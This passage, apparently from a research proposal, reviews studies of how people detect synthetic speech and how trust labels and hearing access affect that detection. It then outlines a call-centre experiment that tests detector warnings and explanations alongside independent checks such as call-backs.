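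In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark the parts of 20 clips that sounded artificial. Some participants saw the audio labelled as coming from a trusted source. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, but people who saw it spent 32 seconds less on each clip. If a label can make people check less without improving their judgement, a fluent explanation might do the same.

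Erscoi and Kinnunen also report that people detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but this result depends heavily on the scoring method. They divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and counted the windows participants marked. Someone who recognised a ten-second clip as fake and placed a single flag on it would score only about 5 per cent. The result shows that people rarely marked the whole of a fake clip, not that they believed it was real.

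A short audio excerpt also works as an explanation only if the agent can hear what is wrong with it. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people, including 15 who were hard of hearing, 17 who were deaf and 17 with cochlear implants. Their ability to detect fake audio depended on how much of the sound they could access, though hard-of-hearing participants did about as well as hearing ones. Some staff would therefore need the reason in words or on a screen.

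A test for call centres could use simulated calls, mostly from genuine callers, and a detector that gives some false warnings and misses some fakes. Agents would receive no warning, a bare warning, or a warning with a reason. They should also be able to ask a security question or call the customer back on a known number, as they can at work. These checks take little time and do not depend on the detector, like a dispatcher's question about whether a patient is breathing. The study should therefore record how often agents use them, as well as how often agents block an honest caller or let a fake one through.
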